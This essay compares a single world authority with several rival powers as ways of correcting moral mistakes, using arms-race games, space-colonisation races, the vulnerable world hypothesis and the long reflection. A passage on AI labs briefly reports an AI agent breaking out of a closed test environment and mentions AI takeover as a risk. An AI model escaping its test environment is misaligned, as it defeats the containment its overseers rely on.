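# One World Authority or Many Powers: Which Could Better Correct Its Moral Mistakes?

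## Two kinds of world order and what it means to correct a value mistake

Close to two hundred sovereign states share the Earth, and no authority above them can make the strongest ones obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the debate over whether humanity would do better under a single authority from Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to judge the quarrels of kings, through Kant, who feared that a universal despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom", to the present. Most of that debate concerns war and liberty. Less attention has gone to which kind of order is better able to find out that its moral views are mistaken and to put right what it did because of them.

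### Singletons

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world whose highest authority lacks either power is not a singleton.

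A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity was strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as one agency. A moral code might also spread to everyone if it told its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could check on one another, outsiders would do better by joining, and eventually everyone would. If the code were detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals, that society would be a singleton.

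These two orders would respond to a moral mistake very differently. Voters in a world republic could remove a government whose policy had come to seem cruel. Under a self-enforcing code, there may be no office that can amend the rule, and the first person to break it for good reasons would lose the favour of everyone who still followed it. A claim about what "a singleton" would do has to hold for both orders, and few such claims will.

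A society under a single authority can still be diverse. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, where many people pursue unrelated goals, and suggests that a superintelligent machine might only guarantee security in the background, hardly noticed by the inhabitants. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which all parties would gain from joint restraint but each has a reason not to hold back. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

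A world government could also come about without anybody planning one. The research organisation Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever people can. If that AI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Its governing board would then decide what happened next for everybody. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and whether the project needs outsiders to keep going. Other countries might also preserve a balance by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the leader shared its models.

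### Orders with more than one power at the top

A world government, as the encyclopedia defines it, unites all humankind under one common political authority. The international lawyer Richard Falk says it needs at least compulsory settlement of disputes under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. A government with all of these would very probably be a singleton, but converged values could also produce a singleton with no government. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if it could not stop a large province from seceding and rearming or, by Bostrom's account, if there were independent space colonies within reach.

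A dominant state is easier to mistake for a singleton. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro describes the United States in the two decades after the Cold War as the world's only great power, with close to half of global military spending. Other states still had considerable freedom of action, and several could deter the United States, meaning they had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. Monteiro includes North Korea among them, since even a poor country can hold out against the strongest military in history if it has nuclear weapons. He reserves the word "hegemon" for a state that controls the external behaviour of all others, which would bring it close to a singleton. In looser usage, a hegemon is just the strongest state, and rivals can resist it.

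Members can leave a treaty, although it too can look like a single authority because many states follow one rule. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines, had 166 parties before Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that all five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The remaining parties expressed "regret". Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and was free to plan for mines again six months later, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in Nielsen and Simpson (2004), similarly lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

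All these arrangements short of a singleton are multipolar, meaning they have several top-level powers, none of which can overrule the others. Specialists in international relations use the word more narrowly. For them, a unipolar system has one great power, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. They disagree about which of these describes the world today. The public was similarly divided in a survey for the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report. About a third of respondents thought the United States was still the dominant superpower, another third saw two dominant powers, the United States and China, and about a quarter thought other countries had strong and independent influence too.

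This disagreement matters little for correcting mistakes. At the time of that report, the United States accounted for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending and China for less than half as much, but neither could simply dictate the other's laws. A world is multipolar when each power can go on acting on its own values despite the others' objections, even if the powers are very unequal.

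### Value mistakes and the steps of correction

A value mistake is a moral or evaluative view that a society acts on and would have good reason to give up. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that present-day societies are making at least one grave mistake of this kind without knowing it. The historical argument is that nearly every past society had moral blind spots and still thought well of itself, so it would be odd if the current generation were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

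The other argument is about probability. Suppose a society has fifteen practices that might be catastrophically wrong, such as imprisoning so many people or neglecting the world's poor, and is 95 percent confident that each one is not. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. The society could therefore be confident in each practice and still be more likely than not to have at least one that is catastrophically wrong.

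The 46 percent figure assumes that the fifteen judgements are independent. But the same habits of moral thinking stand behind all of them, so they may tend to be right or wrong together, which would raise the chance of a clean record above 46 percent, to at most 95. Williams replies, in effect, that the numbers were already generous, because a full list would have many more than fifteen entries, and some would have much more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. That seems right, and the historical argument does not depend on the figure anyway.

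What follows assumes that some changes of value are improvements and does not settle what makes them so.

Correction is the process of getting from a value mistake to something better. Williams divides it into two parts. A society has to recognise what it is doing wrong, and then implement the change, including any restitution it owes. Comparing world orders requires a finer division, so this report uses four steps of its own rather than a standard scheme. First, people have to notice that something may be wrong. Second, they have to work out a better view, since people can feel guilty about a practice without knowing what to do instead. Third, the society has to adopt that view in its laws and habits. Fourth, it has to undo the damage as far as possible.

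We separate the steps because a society can be good at one and very bad at the next. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only once somebody combines these three pieces of knowledge and the result reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. Adoption can fail even where the moral argument is far advanced. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. If the states had ratified it, opponents of slavery could have won the argument and still had no lawful way to act on it at the federal level.

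### Farmed animals as a test case

The treatment of farmed animals is a fair candidate for a present-day value mistake. Slaughterhouses killed 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to UN figures in Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The Sentience Institute estimates that about 74 percent of land livestock, some 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms. Our World in Data, which cites this estimate in *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), cautions that "factory farm" has no agreed definition and that the global figure rests partly on poorly documented assumptions.

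Whether this is a moral catastrophe depends on questions that nobody has settled. Williams gives an example in which modest assumptions are enough to make it one. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then the hundred million pigs Americans slaughter each year are as bad as a million human killings. Someone who thinks only humans have moral standing will reject this calculation, and may be right.

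Suppose factory farming is a mistake. Hens cannot vote, protest or emigrate, so under either order some humans have to notice the mistake for them. In a multipolar world, societies can compare themselves with one that keeps its animals differently, and critics whom one government silences can publish from another country. A singleton would have to find that contrast within itself by tolerating regions and movements that reject the majority's way of farming, as a liberal world republic might well do. But having many powers helps less when the major powers largely share the practice, as they do with factory farming, because a country whose rivals all make the same mistake gets no pressure from them to stop.

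Working out a better view is harder than noticing that the current one may be wrong. People who suspect that cages are cruel may still not know whether to give animals bigger pens, keep them in fields, or stop farming them altogether. The answer depends partly on facts about animal minds and partly on how much those minds count. Separate societies can try different answers and see how each affects the animals, the farmers and the food supply. A singleton could run such trials too, perhaps better ones, because it could deliberately assign different rules to different regions. But the same agency would then choose the experiments and judge the results.

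The two orders differ most over adoption. A country that bans cages on its own raises its farmers' costs, and its shops can buy cheaper eggs from abroad. The European Union, whose laws bind 27 states, shows on a small scale how a common authority can address this problem and how slowly it may act. Animal-welfare groups began a campaign against cages in 2018 and collected nearly 1.4 million signatures. In 2021 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, promised a bill by the end of 2023 but did not deliver one. The organisers sued, and on 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The Commission now plans to phase out cages for hens, replace crates with pens for pigs, and hold imports to equivalent standards, but the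 plan does not cover ducks or rabbits. Leaked proposals would give egg producers a twelve-year transition, until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

A singleton would have no imports to worry about. Once it decided against cages, no producer anywhere could profit from keeping them. But in the European case, a gatekeeper's silence also delayed the change in EU law for years, and progress required a court that could rule against the gatekeeper. Whether a singleton would have such a court, and obey it, depends entirely on the singleton.

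A society that wants to undo the damage cannot compensate the hens it has slaughtered, but it can care for the animals still alive and pay for the change. Williams notes that a vegan transition in the United States would leave half a million meat-processing workers in need of other jobs, and that farmers would have to replace feed crops with vegetables. A singleton could spread such costs over the whole world and keep the industry from moving elsewhere. In a multipolar world some powers would probably hold out, and their animals would go on suffering. But if the new view turned out to be the mistake, the holdouts would still have the breeds and skills that everyone else had given up, and would provide a living example of the alternative.

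The same trade-off recurs throughout the comparison of the two orders. A single authority can end destructive races that no competitor dares to quit on its own, but it has no rivals to check it. As Bostrom puts it, "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Several powers preserve alternatives, but competition can keep them all in a practice that each would rather give up.

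## Races between rival powers and whether only a single authority can stop them

The best-known argument for a singleton starts from negative-sum competition, rivalry that leaves every party worse off than an available agreement would. Its first premise is that some races destroy a civilization, or commit it to a course it cannot leave, before it has had time to find its moral mistakes. The second is that rival powers cannot stop such races by themselves, and the third is that a single authority can. Anyone who accepts all three should want a singleton even if it has serious drawbacks, because a civilization that has destroyed itself cannot correct its mistakes.

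Bostrom names four problems that a good singleton would solve but that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonize space could use up resources that everyone might have shared. One state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or rob the rest of humanity. Competition might also push the whole population towards a way of life that nobody wants, which a singleton could prevent by changing what competition rewards.

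The decisive lead is an odd problem to include on this list, because the winner might well become a singleton itself. Bostrom admits this, but replies that a singleton formed before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly. His reply is a reason to prefer a singleton that people set up early and by agreement over one that the leader of a race imposes later, but not a reason to prefer singletons in general.

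### An arms race as a game

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, must each decide whether to arm or hold back. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by showing restraint and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by arming. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Even if neither is wicked or confused, both arm and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by showing restraint.

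If an authority above the two powers takes 2 points from any power that arms, the payoffs change. Against a restrained rival, arming now earns 2 points and restraint earns 3. Against an armed rival, arming earns 0 and restraint earns 1. Restraint is better in both cases, so both powers choose it and the authority never has to collect the fine. This example illustrates the third premise, and it assumes that the authority can see who is arming, is strong enough to punish them, and is willing to do so.

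The second premise also looks right in this table only because the powers meet once. Real rivals deal with each other year after year. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to arm permanently after the first breach. A cheat then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while an honest power gets 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always *p*, the expected total is 3/(1 − *p*) for honesty and 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) for cheating. Honesty is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more.

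Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, restraint is worthwhile only when *p* to the power of *k* is at least one half. With *p* at 0.9, the agreement can survive six rounds of hidden cheating but not seven. So rivals can police themselves if they catch cheats quickly and expect to keep dealing with each other. But the threat of future punishment is useless if one round of cheating lets the cheat conquer the other side.

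### A race to settle space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a race to colonize interstellar space that might last millions of years. He wanted to know what such a wave of colonization would look like, partly to help astronomers search for aliens. In his model, ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, use the resources there to grow colonies, and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony chooses its own strategy. The model assumes that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

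Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the average number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Then *G* = *N*/*A* is the average number of surviving seeds per colony. Suppose *G* is 3 for colonies at the front. Some could launch sooner, with fewer resources, accept a *G* of 2, and get ahead of the others. Their descendants would become the new front, and some of those would make the same trade again. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when a colony at the front may launch a million seeds and expect one to survive. Colonies then have no more growth to give up for speed.

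Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that cannot support rapid growth likewise survive. The race is a more serious problem than the waste for correcting values, because any colony that stopped to think would lose its place at the front to one that did not.

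This outcome depends heavily on the lack of property rights, and Hanson left coordination between colonies for later work. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson also assumes colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on. If ships could cross very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations, and competition might produce different strategies.

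A singleton could prevent the race, but probably only before the first ships left. Hanson notes that property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and a world government would have the same difficulty enforcing its laws. Before then, it could decide who may launch and what the ships can do. Rivals who wanted to divide up space by treaty would face the same deadline.

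### Inventions that a divided world might not survive

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one, since its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

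His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
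- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade.

Different black balls need different remedies. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, enough of the world's billions of people would do it to ruin civilization, and only police who could intercept nearly all of them could prevent this. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

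Domestic policing would do little about a technology that gave states themselves a reason to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and a nuclear power could wipe out its enemy's missiles by striking first. Each side might attack out of fear that the other was about to, so someone would have to restrain both.

Many people each doing a little damage might also cause a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. Suppose an action saved each person who took it some fraction of a year's income, but devastated civilization if half of humanity took it. Bostrom suspects that a gain of under 1 percent would tempt that half. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 percent to tempt them instead of 1, this would prevent disaster only if the gain lay between 1 and 2 percent. A global authority could compel every state to forbid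 the action.

The argument for a singleton applies less well to accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom has a category for inventions with hidden dangers like this, which even perfectly coordinated parties would go ahead with. A singleton could make such a mistake too, but it has an advantage when people suspect the danger. Bostrom supposes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had found a 1 percent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait, whereas an authority with no rivals could take the ten years.

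Bostrom concludes that extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance would stabilise most of these vulnerabilities. He does not say the world should build them. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

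The argument calls for a narrower power than a singleton's. A global institution would need to settle only the disputes that could devastate civilization, and could leave states alone on everything else. In practice, though, a body that could override any state on weapons could probably override it on many other matters.

The remedy could also make moral mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom says that constant surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Policing whatever nearly everyone condemns could also stop the first people to act against a moral mistake, because they often do things that nearly everyone condemns. In a society that approved of slavery, for example, a Panopticon would have caught everybody who hid a runaway.

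### Why rational rivals fail to agree

The second premise has mostly gone unchallenged so far. War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided between them. Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, draws on the political scientist James Fearon to give two reasons why they may fight anyway.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A war would do 10 worth of damage to each side, and both know that A would have a 60 percent chance of winning. Fighting is then worth an average of 50 to A and 30 to B. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

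Private information can make such a deal impossible. If A has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 85 percent, it will refuse anything under 75. But B still puts A's chances at 60 percent and will offer 70 at most. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because the proof could make retaliation easier to prevent. A leader's resolve is even harder to demonstrate, because anyone can claim to be determined.

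Even if the two states keep no secrets from each other, they may be unable to commit to a settlement. If A accepts 60 percent of the territory, it grows stronger and can later demand more. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Companies solve the same problem with contracts that a government enforces, but sovereign states have nobody to enforce their agreements.

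A singleton would mainly help with commitment. It would still have to find out who was arming in secret, though it could send inspectors without asking permission.

Rivals have some substitutes for an enforcer. Treaty members could hand over large deposits, which they would lose if they cheated. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a state disclose only what a bargain requires. Rivals might even build robots together to enforce their treaty.

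Assadi also gives a good reason not to trust such machines too quickly. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to hide a trick in harmless-looking software for nuclear inspectors. The winning program could make an object with a tiny amount of fissile material pass for a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

### Coordination without a ruler

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin a shared resource unless the state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that managed shared resources without either solution. Assadi describes one of them, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that boats would not interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting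 spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have also protected common land without the state for centuries.

Sovereign states did something similar when they agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. This refutes the second premise as a general rule.

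But these cases are much easier than an arms race. If an Alanya fisher took the wrong spot, the person whose turn it was would find out that day, and the cheat would have gained one catch. A country that kept using CFCs might save some money on refrigerators. Neither could use the gains to overpower the others. Alanya's fishers also lived under the Turkish state, which could keep them from attacking each other even if it had no part in the scheme.

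Nuclear weapons are a harder test, with mixed results. Bostrom counts them as a failure of coordination. Both superpowers knew the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping all or most of their weapons, yet the world's arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads in 1986. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, partly thanks to treaties. By the mid-1960s each superpower could also retaliate after a surprise attack, especially from submarines, so each had much less to gain from striking first. The rivals made their race less dangerous without ending it, though some scholars think avoiding nuclear war also took a good deal of luck.

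The second premise therefore seems true of only some races. Rivals can stop a race without a single authority when they can detect cheating early and survive it, but this is much harder when a secret lead would be decisive.

### Three ways to avoid a future that nobody chose

Assadi writes about the evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a past example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they won the fights over territory.

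By Assadi's account, any one of three conditions could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-term effects.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree to the same bans.
- A strong defensive advantage, where holding territory is much cheaper than taking it, could let each society ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farmers could reach them by ship.

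If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Purely for illustration, if the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.15, so someone with these beliefs should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 15 percent or more. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist but fail to use its power, or might not last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

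The second and third numbers must be estimated for a world that lacks the earlier safeguards. A world too divided to form a government may also be bad at making treaties, and if its chance of no strong coordination is 0.8, the bound rises to 0.24. One would have to be about 97 percent sure of a strong defensive advantage to get the bound below 1 percent with the original first two numbers. Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate, only that dismissing the danger requires very confident beliefs about the distant future. The calculation also sets aside extinction and takeover by AI. If these have a 20 percent chance of happening first, the original 15 percent falls to 12 percent.

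A world government is only one of the three conditions. With the illustrative numbers, there is a 40 percent chance of a world government and a 45 percent chance of having at least one of the other two conditions without it. These figures are not evidence of the real odds, but they show why someone could take destructive competition seriously and still not want a singleton.

But defensive advantage does not help in every race. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that the speed of light gives the first settlers of a region an advantage that might last. If nobody can take a star from those who reach it first, everyone has more reason to hurry. Assadi also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, since what wins a competition may sometimes also be good.

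### The race between AI developers

The companies building the most capable AI systems are now trying to solve a problem of this kind. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

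OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind. In September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, the company paused work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". In the arms-race game, this amounts to holding back alone. It counts against the bleakest reading of the game, in which no lab would ever do so, but a lab gives up much less by pausing briefly after an accident than by falling behind for years.

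The companies would also need a way to tell which of them were near a limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice between ten words.

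Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks, so a lab might stay under the limit and keep racing at that stage.

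This exchange has partly removed the obstacle of private information, since each company published data that labs rarely share. Anthropic goes further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reporting how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could notice cheating that a perplexity score would not reveal.

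Commitment is the weaker part, because the OpenAI proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A company close to a decisive lead would have the most to gain from leaving the agreement, just when the others had the least power to punish it.

Unlike sovereign states, labs have a government above them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a law could do for American labs what the fine does in the arms-race game, and passing it would not require a singleton.

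The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would not bind labs in China, and the United States would have no more right to inspect them than China would to inspect American ones. *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Stopping the race between states would still require either a treaty that each side can check and neither could gain by breaking, or an authority above both. The text also says that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is a reason not to end the race by merging everyone into a single project.

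## Whether a secure single authority would use its time to reflect

A power with rivals risks falling behind whenever it stops to think, because the others may not stop. In Hanson's race to the stars, a colony that pauses loses its place at the front. A secure single authority can wait without being overtaken, and this is the best reason to expect it to correct its mistakes more readily than rival powers would. It can also listen to critics without suspecting that they work for an enemy, and it can admit an error and change course without a competitor profiting from the reform.

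But a singleton that could do all this might never do it, because a secure ruler may just enjoy being in charge. The argument therefore also needs a reason why the people in power would want to find their mistakes, and a remedy in case they lose interest.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a use for such freedom. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's whole future, Ord suggests a strategy in three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, which Ord describes, as quoted in *What is existential security*, as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". It would then enter the long reflection, a period for working out what is worth doing. It would set about achieving its potential only after that.

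Ord wants the reflection to end in "a final answer" about the best kind of future, according to the passages in *Reading List Preview* (2022). This might be the moral truth, if there is one, or the view people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If people would not converge, Ord would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views. Ord guesses that it would be worth waiting "centuries (or more)" for this answer before making any major irreversible change.

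The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested much longer periods. In two 2018 interviews reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a pause of a million years. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of that time, and the same share of an 80,000-hour career is 48 minutes.

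The plan requires a very low risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 each year, a civilization would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 years of reflection. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 95,000.

The authority must also avoid irreversible steps and keep the debate open. MacAskill would commit the reflection only to things that seem good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, empathy and time, and not to any one method of moral reasoning. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that many centuries of such reflection would be worthwhile before humanity locked in its values or spread to other stars.

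Neither Ord nor MacAskill asks for a world state. Ord guesses that a "bare minimum" of binding international constraints would provide security better than a single point of control, which might lock in bad values. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill gives the founding of a world government as an example of an event that could fix one value system in place for a very long time. The case for a singleton therefore adds to their plan the claim that only a single authority could carry it out.

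### Different societies under one authority

A singleton that wanted to find its mistakes would need more than philosophers. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep "an internal ecology of different societies", partly to make up for having removed its rivals and people's ways to leave. A superintelligent machine in charge might go further and make its population more diverse with evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants, keep the best and vary those again.

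Under such an authority, people who had only seen societies with slaughterhouses could visit one without them. Bostrom is right that a singleton need not share the rigidity and lack of imagination of some large human bureaucracies.

Somebody has to decide what "doing best" means. If the authority ranks its regions by the price of eggs, regions that keep hens in cages will rank highest, and the selection will reinforce the mistake it was supposed to reveal. Evolutionary algorithms cannot solve this problem, because they need a measure of success before they can start. The regions would have to be free to argue that the centre had chosen the wrong measure. An authority that allowed this would already be quite good at hearing criticism. Bostrom suggests the internal ecology only for a good singleton, and a bad one could abolish it.

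### Whether security makes anyone look for mistakes

Having no rivals would remove an excuse for not reflecting, but would not by itself give the authority a motive to reflect. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish two kinds of motivation. Someone may want to help the poor and believe that this is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if it turned out not to be. Someone else may want to do whatever is best, and would switch causes on learning of a better one. Only the second person has much reason to question their own values.

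MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second attitude is rare. They note that politicians pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is badly wrong. People mostly want more of what they like, including their own power. If that is true of politicians who might lose the next election, it is probably no less true of rulers whose power is secure.

Security might even make people worse at telling good ideas from bad ones. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, points out that ideas spread partly because they help the people who hold them survive and have children. This filter would be much weaker in a society with population limits, little or no war and no expansion into space. Larks also thinks that a society full of engineers gives logical thinking high status, which benefits moral philosophy, and that a society that had stopped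 building things might lose this benefit. But an idea can help its believers win wars without being morally right, so losing the filter is bad only to the extent that it favoured morally right ideas.

The researcher Wei Dai doubts that a lack of time is the main problem. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) lists flaws that more thinking would not cure by itself. People are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible arguments, they treat morality as a contest for status, and they overestimate their skill at philosophy. Dai still has some hope, because humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time. Dai advises preserving the conditions for that progress and not giving anyone "the power to permanently derail" it.

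This advice is awkward for a singleton to follow, because an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy probably has the power that Dai wants nobody to have.

Ord replied in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the two proposals are parts of the same thing. Ord is hopeful because of three thousand years of moral progress, which came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, often when very few people were free to think about such questions. Ord would be cautious about giving the reflection a formal structure, since that could raise the chance of getting stuck. Another participant credits much of the progress to a network of people with different blind spots, who could point out each other's errors. A liberal world republic could have such a network, but because of its liberalism rather than its security.

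In 2018, the researcher Lukas Gloor considered the case for leaving hard moral questions to wiser descendants. He argued that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control of the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. The freedom to decide later is therefore most useful in futures that already have less need of it. The idea of a singleton spending centuries in patient debate likewise assumes that patient people are in charge. A fair comparison would be between the kind of singleton and the kind of rival powers that the world is likely to get, but nobody has any data on the likely singleton.

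### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

If everyone who thought for long enough arrived at the right view and then acted on it, it would hardly matter who was in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that under those conditions even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future, and that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. In 2018 MacAskill also hoped that, if a correct moral view exists, well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it.

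*Convergence and Compromise* is much less hopeful. It asks whether most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it.

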